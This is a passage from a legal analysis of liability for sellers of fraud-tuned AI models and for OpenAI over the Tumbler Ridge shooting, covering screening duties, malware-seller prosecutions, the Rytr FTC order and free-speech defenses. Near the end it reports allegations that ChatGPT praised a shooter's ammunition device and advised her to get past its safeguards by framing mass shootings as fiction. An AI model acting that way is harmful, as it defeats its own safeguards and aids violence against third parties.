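Closing all 2,390 flagged accounts would cut off about five honest customers for every criminal, while ignoring the flags would let 400 criminals keep using the model. A sensible seller would investigate instead. It might ask what the customer uses the model for, limit bulk messaging in the meantime, and have a person review the account. The 14-day wait in the Smith & Wesson code similarly delayed suspicious purchases without forbidding them.

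If each review takes 15 minutes and costs $40 an hour, reviewing every flag would take about 600 hours and cost about $24,000, or 24 cents per buyer. If reviewers identify 90% of the criminals and clear 90% of the honest customers, the seller would close 360 criminal accounts and 199 honest ones. Almost two-thirds of the closed accounts would belong to criminals, compared with one-sixth of the flagged accounts.

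Whether a court would find it negligent to skip this step depends on how much loss the step would prevent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required when it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If one in ten of the 360 criminals would otherwise have taken $80,000 each and could not find another tool, the reviews would prevent $2.88 million in losses. If only one in a thousand fits that description, the expected saving is $28,800, barely more than the cost of the reviews, before counting the 199 honest customers who lost their accounts. The seller's best argument is therefore that fraudsters would move to another service, as WormGPT's maker argued when he closed WormGPT.

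Flags may also support an entrustment claim by giving the seller reason to know of a danger. This can give sellers an incentive not to check at all. New York and California remove that incentive for gun companies by making it a violation to have no controls. A flag that is right one time in six would probably not establish reason to know by itself, but a flag followed by a review that found scam scripts probably would.

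Sellers should also keep checking buyers after the sale, because a fraudster can sign up with a stolen identity or a fake document like those OnlyFake sold, or buy someone else's account. Blocking an account achieves little if its owner can register again, an issue in the OpenAI case discussed below. For a hosted model, a customer's behavior over several weeks is better evidence than the name on the form.

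### Privacy and small developers

Monitoring customers involves reading what they write, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Software can search for patterns of fraud without showing every conversation to an employee, but somebody must still read the flagged ones. In the example, the flagged conversations include messages from 1,990 honest people. Some customers also have good reasons not to give their names, such as hiding from a violent partner, and others have no accepted ID.

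Checking every customer's ID would also make a seller a target for the identity thieves it is trying to exclude. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that an attack on an outside contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. Checking only customers who want bulk access or automated calling would reduce this risk and still cover many scam operations.

The burden is proportionally heavier for small sellers. Review costs grow with the number of customers, so a business with 1,000 buyers would have about 24 flags and six hours of work at the same rates. But building the system, paying an identity service and protecting the records cost about the same at any size. A legislature could give small sellers a simpler duty, but fraud-tuned models have mostly come from small sellers. Basing the duty on risk would make more sense, so that a two-person firm selling persuasive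 romance scripts had to do much more than one offering a writing tool for schools.

### Why checks cannot follow published weights

All these checks assume that the seller has accounts it can open or close, which an open-weight developer does not. The developer can screen the first recipients, but that no longer works once one of them shares the file. In February 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly, and Meta could not retrieve the copies.

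New York faces a similar problem with guns, because people can download designs and make weapons on a 3D printer. The New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C* (2026), a budget bill signed on May 27 according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026), extended the gun industry law to "digital firearm manufacturing code". It also made it a crime to knowingly sell or distribute this code, or sell access to it, to anyone without both a state gunsmith license and a federal firearms license. A supplier has a defense if it reasonably believed that the recipient would not use the code illegally, or if neither of them was in New York.

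This rule is the closest existing example of a duty on people who supply dangerous files, but it would fit language models badly. A gun file has one main use, and the state already licenses the people who may use it, whereas a general model has millions of lawful uses and no license identifies its proper users. Someone who posts a file publicly also has no particular recipient to form a reasonable belief about. Applying the rule to every open-weight model would come close to banning their publication.

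A narrower statute could cover only models that someone has tuned or advertised for deception. California law presumes that a gun product is abnormally dangerous if its features make it "most suitable for assaultive purposes", and a court could similarly ask whether a model is mainly suited to fraud. The statute would need an exception for companies that use such models to train staff to recognize scams.

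The New York bill also requires 3D printers sold in the state to block the printing of guns, but only after experts recommend standards and officials write the rules. If the experts find the technology infeasible, the state need not issue rules until they find that it is feasible. A legislature could likewise wait until somebody has shown that safeguards can survive further training before requiring open-weight developers to use them.

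Until then, a screening duty would have to fall on the firm that downloads the model, tunes it on scam scripts and sells subscriptions. That firm has customers, servers and a way to take payment, so it can check who is buying. When a fraudster tunes the same model on a home computer, there is no seller to screen them.

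## NanoCore and Rytr: action against sellers of dual-use software

Federal authorities can use general statutes on computer crime and deceptive business practices to act against a software seller, even without a screening law. They have done so in two cases involving dual-use software, which has both lawful and harmful uses. In 2018 a federal judge sent Taylor Huddleston to prison over NanoCore, a remote-access program he had advertised as a tool for managing computers. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from selling a generator of customer reviews, but it cancelled the order a year later. Huddleston pleaded guilty and Rytr settled, so no court had to decide how far either kind of liability extends.

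### Huddleston's two products

Huddleston, a young programmer from Hot Springs, Arkansas, sold his software on Hack Forums, where WormGPT went on sale in 2023. He wrote the programs Net Seal in 2012 and NanoCore in 2014, and advertised NanoCore as a utility for managing desktop computers remotely, according to SecurityWeek. Such programs are legal, and technical staff routinely use them to repair colleagues' machines. NanoCore, which cost $25 according to The Hacker News (2018), could also steal passwords, emails and instant messages, and secretly turn on a webcam.

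Net Seal was licensing software that other developers used to collect payment for their programs and prevent copying. One of them, Virginia college student Zachary Shames, sold Limitless, a program that records what people type. According to the indictment, quoted in Krebs on Security (2017), Shames made at least 1,000 payments to Huddleston. Huddleston helped Shames distribute malware to 3,000 people, who used it to infect 16,000 computers.

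Prosecutors charged Huddleston with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting other people's computer intrusions, not with breaking into computers himself. He pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting on July 25, 2017, and admitted that he had intended his products for malicious use, according to the Justice Department's *Arkansas Man Pleads Guilty to Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2017). In February 2018 Judge Liam O'Grady sentenced him to 33 months in prison and two years of supervised release. The maximum was ten years, and prosecutors had asked for seven, the Associated Press reported.

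The number of people he harmed is uncertain. The Justice Department published two accounts of the case on the day of the sentencing. *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018) reports that NanoCore's users infected or tried to infect tens of thousands of computers, while *Man Sentenced for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018) puts the figure at over 100,000. Both figures include failed attempts, so neither is a count of victims.

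### The toolmaker's argument

Before he pleaded guilty, Huddleston told Kevin Poulsen of The Daily Beast, a news site, that he had written a harmless tool that hackers pirated and abused. He had also used Net Seal to cancel the licenses of customers who boasted about illegal use. He complained of a double standard because the FBI does not raid the companies behind TeamViewer and VNC, two well-known remote-access programs that criminals also misuse. Poulsen reported that some experts worried the case could affect any developer whose work criminals might adopt in unforeseeable ways.

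That concern is reasonable. Security testers write programs that break into computers to find their clients' weaknesses before criminals do. If a customer's misuse were enough to convict the author, many of them would have to stop publishing their work.

Mark Rumold, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, read the charges more narrowly. He told Krebs on Security that the government was not treating the sale of a remote-access program as a crime in itself, and that the case would depend on Huddleston's intent. But he said that no precise set of facts separates lawful selling from criminal conspiracy. An honest developer therefore cannot be sure in advance whether selling a product is lawful.

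Allison Nixon, a researcher at the security company Flashpoint, doubted Huddleston's account. PayPal kept suspending Hack Forums sellers for their links to crime, so a working payment system was valuable there. She thought Net Seal's license checks existed largely to protect sellers' income. She also said that Huddleston could not have earned nearly as much on a forum with fewer criminals.

The most damaging evidence against Huddleston was his own Skype logs. According to Krebs on Security (2018), he denied responsibility until prosecutors produced the logs, which showed him routinely helping buyers work out how to secretly access other people's computers. TeamViewer's makers are not known to have done anything similar, which answers most of his complaint about a double standard.

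The intent requirement protects toolmakers who expect some misuse but do not intend it. The Justice Department's plea agreement with David Bukoski, who ran a service for knocking websites offline, described the required state of mind as "the knowledge and intention of helping a person commit" the offense. The protection is weaker in practice because a developer with a good defense may still plead guilty to avoid risking a long sentence. Rumold had expected prosecutors to struggle if Huddleston went to trial.

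### LuminosityLink and the administrator's label

Colton Grubbs of Kentucky sold a similar program, LuminosityLink, from 2015 to 2017. His *Plea Agreement* (2018), filed in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky, describes his conduct more fully than the Justice Department's announcements describe Huddleston's. Grubbs charged $39.99 and had more than 6,000 customers. He told the public that LuminosityLink was a legitimate tool for system administrators, but admitted knowing that many customers used it to control computers without their owners' permission.

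Grubbs's marketing contradicted the label. It emphasized that buyers could install the program without alerting anyone and that the program would stop security software from removing it. An administrator working on an employer's own computers rarely needs either feature. Grubbs also answered private questions about avoiding detection and recruited at least 19 volunteers to help customers, some of them through a Skype group that he monitored.

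Grubbs pleaded guilty to conspiring to gain unauthorized access to computers, conspiring to launder money and hiding property from an FBI search. His case is the closest criminal parallel to the hypothetical firm and its "helpful assistant for everyone". Describing his software respectably did not protect him, because his adverts and private messages showed what he knew. Without similar evidence, prosecutors would find it much harder to prove that the firm agreed to help with fraud.

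The OnlyFake prosecution, described earlier, raised fewer questions about dual use because a fake ID has far fewer honest uses than a remote-access program or a language model.

A criminal conviction could also help the retired person who lost $80,000. Federal judges must generally order people convicted of fraud to repay identifiable victims, although they can decline when there are too many victims to calculate each loss. The retired person would have to be a victim of the crime the seller was convicted of, and prosecutors might have proved only a few frauds. In a separate civil suit, many courts would not let the seller deny facts that were necessary to the conviction.

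### The complaint against Rytr

Rytr offered to write 43 kinds of text, including emails, blog posts and story plots. A subscription cost $9 a month for 100,000 characters or $29 for unlimited text, and the company earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023, according to the FTC's *Complaint*. In April 2021 Rytr added a tool that wrote testimonials and reviews after a user chose a tone and typed a few words.

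The Commission objected that the reviews contained details the user had never supplied. When one user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the tool produced a positive review, written as if by a dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat, and anyone who posted it unchanged would almost certainly have been lying.

The Commission found from Rytr's own records that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. It cited one subscriber who produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022 alone, and another who produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services.

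In September 2024 the Commission charged Rytr with giving its users the means to deceive consumers, and with unfairly offering a tool that was likely to cause substantial harm consumers could not avoid. It also alleged that the tool had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled, and in December the Commission voted 3–2 to make the order final. The order barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or advertised for that purpose, but did not restrict the rest of its business.

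Some consumer groups thought the order was too mild. They wanted Rytr to block requests clearly meant to produce reviews in bulk, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, wanted the company to keep records of its training data. The FTC (2024) declined to change the order. It answered objections from technology trade groups and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz by saying that the case was narrow and that offering a review generator was not automatically illegal.

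### "Means and instrumentalities"

The charge about giving users the means to deceive rests on the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the doctrine extends that ban to companies that supply others with the means to deceive the public. The doctrine comes from *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery Co.* (1922). Winsted had falsely labeled clothing as wool and argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops that bought the clothing knew the labels were false. The Supreme Court held Winsted responsible because it had given the shops a way to deceive their customers.

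*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) sorts later cases into several groups. Some suppliers sold products that were inherently deceptive or useful only for breaking the law, such as punch boards made for illegal lotteries. Others wrote misleading sales material that someone else repeated to consumers. Ferguson argued that the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the product illegally.

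His example of a knowing supplier was *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC* (1963). A clockmaker had licensed its famous trademark to another company, which used it to pass off clocks as the clockmaker's own. The court held the clockmaker liable because it knew about the deception and did nothing to stop it.

The doctrine resembles negligence in making a supplier answer for what somebody else does, but the two differ in most other respects.

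| | Negligence | Means and instrumentalities |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | The person harmed | The FTC |
| What the supplier did wrong | Failed to take reasonable care toward someone to whom it owed a duty | Gave others the means to deceive consumers |
| Supplier's knowledge | Not required, though it affects what care was reasonable | Required for a dual-use product, but "reason to know" is enough |
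| Harm | An actual loss, usually an injury or damage to property | Conduct likely to mislead consumers, even if no particular victim comes forward |
| Usual result | Compensation | An order to stop |

The FTC therefore does not need to establish a duty to the public, the element missing in *Hamilton*, or get past the economic loss rule. But victims may receive nothing, because the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the provision the FTC had long used to win refunds in court did not authorize them.

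A rule the Commission proposed in 2024 could have provided another route to refunds. It would have banned supplying goods or services to anyone the supplier knew or had reason to know would use them to impersonate a business or government agency. The Commission can seek refunds for breaches of its rules, so victims of a model that imitated a bank's fraud department might have benefited. The Commission dropped an earlier version, which had no knowledge requirement, after commenters objected that it would punish suppliers who had no idea what their customers were doing.

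Victims might also use the doctrine through state law. Connecticut's consumer protection statute, which the families used in *Soto*, requires courts to follow the FTC's interpretations of Section 5. The retired person could argue under that statute that the firm had supplied the means of deception. No one appears to have tested this argument against the seller of a language model.

### The dissents and the reversal

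Ferguson thought the Commission was treating a tool as illegal because someone might misuse it, as someone might misuse a pencil, printer or word processor. He noted that the complaint did not identify any published review written with Rytr. He warned that the theory threatened free speech, because the product helped people write. But he said he might have supported the complaint if the tool had no legitimate use.

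The other dissent, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024), focused on the benefits that the Commission had ignored and described the tool as a drafting aid. A dog owner might read the generated line about shedding, remember that the dog had shed more, and correct the review before posting it. Holyoak also objected that the Commission was using settlements to advance theories that a court would probably reject.

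The law firm Kelley Drye also noticed that the complaint alleged no underlying deception, and called the charge unusual because the Commission normally alleges one alongside it.

Ferguson became chairman in 2025. That July, the White House told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The Commission set aside the Rytr order on December 22, 2025, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The decision listed only two commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, and Rytr consented to it.

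In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC concluded that the complaint against Rytr did not describe a violation of Section 5. Rytr had not written deceptive marketing material itself, and its tool was not inherently deceptive, because an honest customer could use it for a first draft. The records showed that some users had generated thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known that they were using the reviews to deceive. The unfairness charge failed because the Commission had not shown likely injury or properly weighed the tool's benefits. The Commission also set the order aside on policy grounds, because an order without a legal violation behind it helped no consumer and burdened a young industry.

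The legal reasoning is strong on publication, since a review that stays on a user's computer misleads nobody, but it is less convincing on what Rytr should have known. Rytr held the records, and no honest reviewer would write 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month. Investigators could perhaps have supplied the missing evidence by matching drafts to reviews posted online and asking who at Rytr had looked at the usage figures. The reversal therefore does not prove that a better-supported complaint would have failed.

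It also has limited weight as a precedent. Nobody contested it, so no court tested it or the settlement it replaced, and future commissioners could read Section 5 differently. But even these two commissioners, who wanted to protect AI companies, accepted that a supplier is liable if it has reason to know that a customer will use its product to deceive. That standard is easier to meet than the one for aiding and abetting, which requires a plaintiff to prove knowing assistance.

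### What the sellers knew about their users

The authorities had evidence of misuse in all three cases, but only the sellers of NanoCore and LuminosityLink had discussed it with their customers.

| | NanoCore | LuminosityLink | Rytr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public description | Utility for managing desktop computers | Legitimate tool for system administrators | Writing assistant |
| Evidence about users | They infected or tried to infect tens of thousands of computers or more | Many controlled computers without permission | Some generated thousands of reviews, but no published review was identified |
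| Seller's contact with misusers | Skype advice on getting into computers secretly | Private messages and a volunteer support team | None alleged |
| Seller's state of mind | Admitted intending malicious use | Admitted knowing of unauthorized use | No knowledge alleged |
| Outcome | 33 months in prison | Guilty plea | Order, later set aside |

A knowing seller of a fraud-tuned model that coaches its customers is comparable to Huddleston and Grubbs. The comparison is less certain for a firm that trained its model on scam scripts but never discusses fraud with anyone. Prosecutors would have little proof that the firm meant to help customers commit fraud, although the FTC might compare the model to a punch board made for illegal lotteries. The firm would answer, as it would to an aiding and abetting claim, that its model also has lawful uses.

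The Commission's treatment of Rytr suggests a reply. Even when it set the order aside, it looked for a lawful use of the review tool itself and did not rely on Rytr's ability to write blog posts. Under that approach, the firm would have to show an honest use for the scam training, not just for the model as a whole.

A careless seller that hasn't read its logs is closer to Rytr. Under the approach the Commission took in 2025, the logs alone would probably not be enough to make it liable. If a complaint or an internal review gave the seller reason to know that a particular account was being used for fraud, and it kept supplying that account, it would resemble the clockmaker in *Waltham Watch*.

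The developer of the base model usually has a better defense than Rytr had, because its product has far more lawful uses. But its distance from the fraudster would not be enough to protect it. Huddleston's guilty plea covered the licensing software he supplied to Shames, who sold the keylogger, even though Huddleston himself did not break into the 16,000 computers. A company that hosts a model for the firm, or processes its payments, could face a similar charge if it meant to help the fraud.

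Shames relied on Net Seal while selling his program and paid Huddleston repeatedly, whereas an open-weight developer has no comparable relationship with the firm.

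## M.G. v. OpenAI: negligent entrustment pleaded against an AI company

The FTC dropped its case against Rytr partly because nobody had alleged that Rytr knew what particular customers were doing. OpenAI, by contrast, knew a good deal about Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. It closed her account in June 2025, but she opened another. On February 10, 2026, aged 18, she killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

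On April 29, a 12-year-old girl identified in the case only as M.G., whom the attacker had shot in the head and neck, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in California. Hers was one of seven suits that victims and relatives filed that month. The plaintiffs accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack, and say its product was defective. Michigan Public (2026) quotes M.G.'s complaint, which describes the model GPT-4o as "built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". Her second count is negligent entrustment, the claim that succeeded for Janet Delana against a gun shop. No court appears to have decided whether it can succeed against an AI company.

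### Two acts of supply

An entrustment claim based on Van Rootselaar's first registration would be weak, because OpenAI then had no more reason to distrust her than any other new user. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's published policy allowed people whose accounts it had closed to register again. They rely on the second account she opened after the ban, which they call a second act of supply. By the time she opened it, the company had read enough of her conversations to decide that she should not be using the product.

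A useful comparison is *Osborn v. Hertz* (1988), in which a California appeals court held that Hertz did not have to look into the driving record of a sober customer with a valid license. That rule protects a company that does not know about a customer's dangerous driving, but it would not obviously protect one that had taken a car back from a customer for driving dangerously and rented him another the next week, because the bad record would be in its own files.

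The entrustment count would also impose a lighter duty on OpenAI than the claim that it should have called the police. A duty to report would make the company judge which violent conversations are serious and pass those private messages to the authorities. Under the entrustment theory, it only had to stop serving a person it had already decided to stop serving. Causation is harder to show under this theory, however, because a call to the police might have brought officers to her door, whereas a lasting ban would have left her with her guns and access to other chatbots.

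### The count against the elements

Some of the facts behind the count are no longer in dispute, but others are still only allegations.

| Element | Established or admitted | Alleged or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Van Rootselaar had a second account after the ban | Whether letting her register again counts as supplying her |
| A chattel | ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own servers | Whether a hosted service is a chattel at all |
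| Reason to know of the danger | OpenAI flagged and closed the first account over violent content | That safety staff wanted to call the police and leaders overruled them; that OpenAI could have recognized her on return |
| Dangerous use | She discussed gun violence with ChatGPT | That ChatGPT helped her plan the attack |
| Physical harm | Eight people died and dozens suffered injuries | Nothing significant |
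| Causation | Nothing yet | That the second account contributed to the attack |

The plaintiffs' evidence is strongest on knowledge, at least for the first account. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), they allege that an automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", and that a safety team then reviewed it and recommended a referral to the police. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, the global affairs chief whom the plaintiffs blame, took part in the decision about the referral. Who made that decision matters to the company's reputation and perhaps to punitive damages, but much less to entrustment, because the reviewers' knowledge counts as the company's.

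The ban is more useful to the plaintiffs than K-Mart's general policy on drunk customers was in the Florida gun case, because it shows what OpenAI believed about one person. Altman's public apology is less useful. He wrote that he was sorry the company had not alerted law enforcement, which confirms that it didn't but does not show that the law required it to.

OpenAI's knowledge about the second account is harder to prove. Section 390 does not require a supplier to look for warning signs, so if Van Rootselaar returned with a new email address and nothing linking the two accounts, OpenAI can argue that it did not know who she was. The same name, phone number, device or payment card would make that argument difficult. The plaintiffs will also argue that OpenAI can't rely on failing to recognize a banned user when it invited her back under its own policy. A judge might see that as close to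 the willful blindness in *Global-Tech*, although OpenAI could equally have adopted a lenient readmission policy because it believed most banned users deserve another chance.

Section 390 lists youth among the reasons a person may be unfit to have a dangerous thing, which may also help M.G. In a ruling on the evidence, the judge described Van Rootselaar as having told ChatGPT that she was a minor with mental health problems. A supplier that is told this by the user is better placed to see the danger than the shop that sold a rifle to Nancy Lanza.

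The dangerous-use element deserves more attention than it gets. In an ordinary entrustment case, the user injures someone with the thing supplied. Van Rootselaar injured people with guns, and ChatGPT was at most a source of advice and encouragement. A court could hold that planning a shooting with a chatbot is a dangerous use of it, but that would go beyond the car and firearm cases.

### OpenAI's answers

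OpenAI first asked the court to send the cases to Canada. It invoked *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets an American judge dismiss a suit that a foreign court could hear more conveniently. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarizes the argument that the witnesses and much of the evidence on causation are in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a California subpoena. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's list of the local matters involved: "law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools". The list suggests OpenAI would argue at trial that several Canadian institutions had a better chance than it did to stop the shooter.

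The plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI made its decisions in California. Their position is a little awkward because M.G.'s mother had already sued in British Columbia's Supreme Court, as Patriquin (2026) reported in March in *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI*. American courts also give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court than to a local plaintiff's.

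The choice of country could decide the outcome. Canada's Supreme Court caps awards for pain and suffering at a sum now under C$500,000, however severe the injury. It has also been cautious about imposing liability for carelessly giving a dangerous person the means to do harm. In *Rankin's Garage & Sales v. J.J.* (2018), it held that a garage that left a car unlocked with the keys inside owed no duty to a teenager injured when his friend stole and crashed it, because the evidence did not show that the garage should have foreseen such an injury. M.G. could distinguish that case because OpenAI had specific notice about one person, but she would start from a less favorable precedent.

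OpenAI's second argument is that it owed no duty. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post drawing on TechCrunch's reporting and a court order, the company denies having the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" whose patient threatens an identifiable person. That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later did. California's Supreme Court held that the therapist had to take reasonable care to protect her.

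OpenAI's argument is strong against the claim that it should have called the police. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI is not their doctor. California's highest court held in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that a defendant generally has no duty to protect people from someone else unless it has a special relationship with one of them or helped create the danger. The argument is weaker against entrustment, because that claim concerns something OpenAI did. If giving the attacker a second account made the attack more likely, OpenAI helped create the danger and M.G. does not need the therapist's rule.

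OpenAI also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs claim that updates in fall 2025 made violent content easier for her to get. OpenAI replies that after a series of cautious answers, she complained about the new versions and said she would use another company's AI, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by over 90%.

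These figures help OpenAI on causation, since they suggest that ChatGPT mattered little to her in the last months and that she had alternatives. But they may hurt it on knowledge, because a shop assistant who had refused the same customer 1,800 times would have become suspicious. OpenAI might answer that software issued the refusals and no employee was tracking them. The plaintiffs can cite chat excerpts published by the magazine Mother Jones. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) relays the magazine's findings that the chatbot praised a 3D-printed ammunition device she had made, and advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction.

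### The case in December 2026

Thirty more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on September 2. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counted 37 claims in all.

British Columbia's government filed its own suit on September 21. "One telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's national police] could have prevented the tragedy," its lawyers wrote, as quoted in Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province wants OpenAI to pay for a replacement school and mental health care, and wants a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. Before the filing, Lee wrote in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning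 Is the Hard Part* that the province's legal theory was new and the obstacles were real.

One of those obstacles is that the province is claiming money it spent because other people were hurt. Connecticut's courts rejected Bridgeport's claim for the costs of gun violence on that ground, and in 2019 California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a gas leak recover lost income when they had suffered no injury or property damage. The province's suit may therefore be more instructive than M.G.'s for the hypothetical retired person who lost $80,000, although that person's loss is more direct than a government's.

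On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed, allowing only narrow redactions, such as practical instructions for making weapons. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of people's electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, victims of a fraud-tuned model could more easily obtain a subscriber's conversations from the seller.

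The unredacted version of OpenAI's motion on duty became public four days later. The company had filed the motion weeks earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Corley does not appear to have ruled on that motion or on the motions to move the cases to Canada, and the disputed allegations remain unproven.

### The Florida State University suit

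The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, and her claims include negligent entrustment. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

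That argument is considerably stronger without a ban than it would be in M.G.'s case. The widow apparently has nothing like the June 2025 review, in which employees looked at one user's conversations and decided to ban the user, so she has to rely mainly on what the gunman typed.

Her case therefore raises the question of whether a company has reason to know something that only its software has processed, a question M.G.'s lawyers may be able to avoid. The Restatement defines "reason to know" as having information from which a reasonable person would infer the fact. OpenAI had the messages on its servers, so in one sense it had the information. But a company can't draw an inference from a conversation no person has seen, unless a court treats the model's processing of the words as the company's own. The Florida ruling could matter a great deal to careless sellers of fraud-tuned models who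 have not read their logs.

Florida law also helps the widow because *Kitchen v. K-Mart* allows negligent entrustment claims against sellers, not just lenders. However, her case has no equivalent of the K-Mart clerk who served the drunk buyer face to face.

### The murder manual

OpenAI's defense in Florida also relies on the First Amendment. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the widow's reply that it doesn't protect the company. If a model's answers are protected speech, a court can't treat them like a defective product. Courts usually apply the rule from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court protected even the advocacy of violence unless the speaker means to incite imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. Few chatbot conversations would fall within that exception.

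The leading case on written instructions for crime is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin Press, a small Colorado publisher, sold *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual for contract killers. James Perry bought it by mail. A man who wanted his disabled son's medical settlement hired Perry, who murdered the boy, the boy's mother and a nurse in Maryland in March 1993. Perry followed the book closely, including in his choice of rifle. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting.

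To get a quick ruling on the First Amendment, Paladin took the unusual step of accepting, for the purposes of its motion, that it had marketed the book to criminals, that it knew and intended that some would use it to plan murders for hire, and that it had helped Perry. It added that it also sold to crime writers, police officers and curious readers. The trial judge ruled for Paladin because the book did not urge anyone to act imminently, but the Fourth Circuit reversed. Judge Michael Luttig reasoned that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy, whereas giving detailed instructions with the intent to help a crime is a form of assistance, even if it is done in words. Someone who explains to a burglar how to open a particular safe likewise has no free-speech defense.

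Two parts of the opinion limit its reach. Luttig thought the First Amendment might require proof of intent, not just foreseeable misuse, before a publisher could be liable. He also stressed how little lawful purpose the book seemed to have. But he did not rely only on Paladin's concessions, since he thought a jury could infer its intent from the text and the marketing alone. Paladin settled in 1999 for several million dollars and agreed to stop selling the book, so no jury considered the question.

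The facts are close to those of a fraud-tuned model. Paladin's crime writers correspond to a bank that might use scam scripts to train its staff. Its catalog corresponds to the Hack Forums adverts in which WormGPT's seller promised illegal uses. The model is arguably worse than the book because it writes a new message for each victim and adjusts it when the victim hesitates, whereas Perry had to apply general instructions himself.

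### Is a model's output speech?

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the best-known American decision on whether a chatbot's words are speech. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots modeled on *Game of Thrones* characters. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbots' words, regardless of who or what produced them. Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She let most of the claims continue, including a claim that Google aided and abetted the company by supporting it while knowing of the dangers.

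Conway's ruling was provisional and left the company free to try again with better arguments. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects AI output. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), argue that it generally does. Developers make choices that shape the output, and even if nobody counts as its speaker, users have a right to read it and to use it in composing their own speech. They can point to *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda through the mail. Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), counters that a developer does not communicate anything through a particular output, because it has not read the output, may disagree with it, and builds a system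 that can produce almost any message.

Salib's argument is weaker for a seller that tuned its model to produce particular messages, since that seller chose what the model would tell people. But a seller that claims the scam messages as its own expression is claiming authorship of a fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect, so a knowing seller gains little from either theory. *United States v. Hansen* (2023) supports this view because the Supreme Court treated speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act as unprotected.

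Careless sellers have more to gain from the free-speech defense. Courts have generally rejected negligence suits against publishers whose readers hurt themselves or others, and in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) the Supreme Court required at least recklessness before a state can punish someone for making threats. A judge who regards a model's output as speech might hesitate to impose liability for carelessness. The victim's best answer would be to challenge the company's decision to supply the account, rather than the model's words. M.G.'s second count does this, which lets her lawyers argue that refusing service to one dangerous person censors no message.

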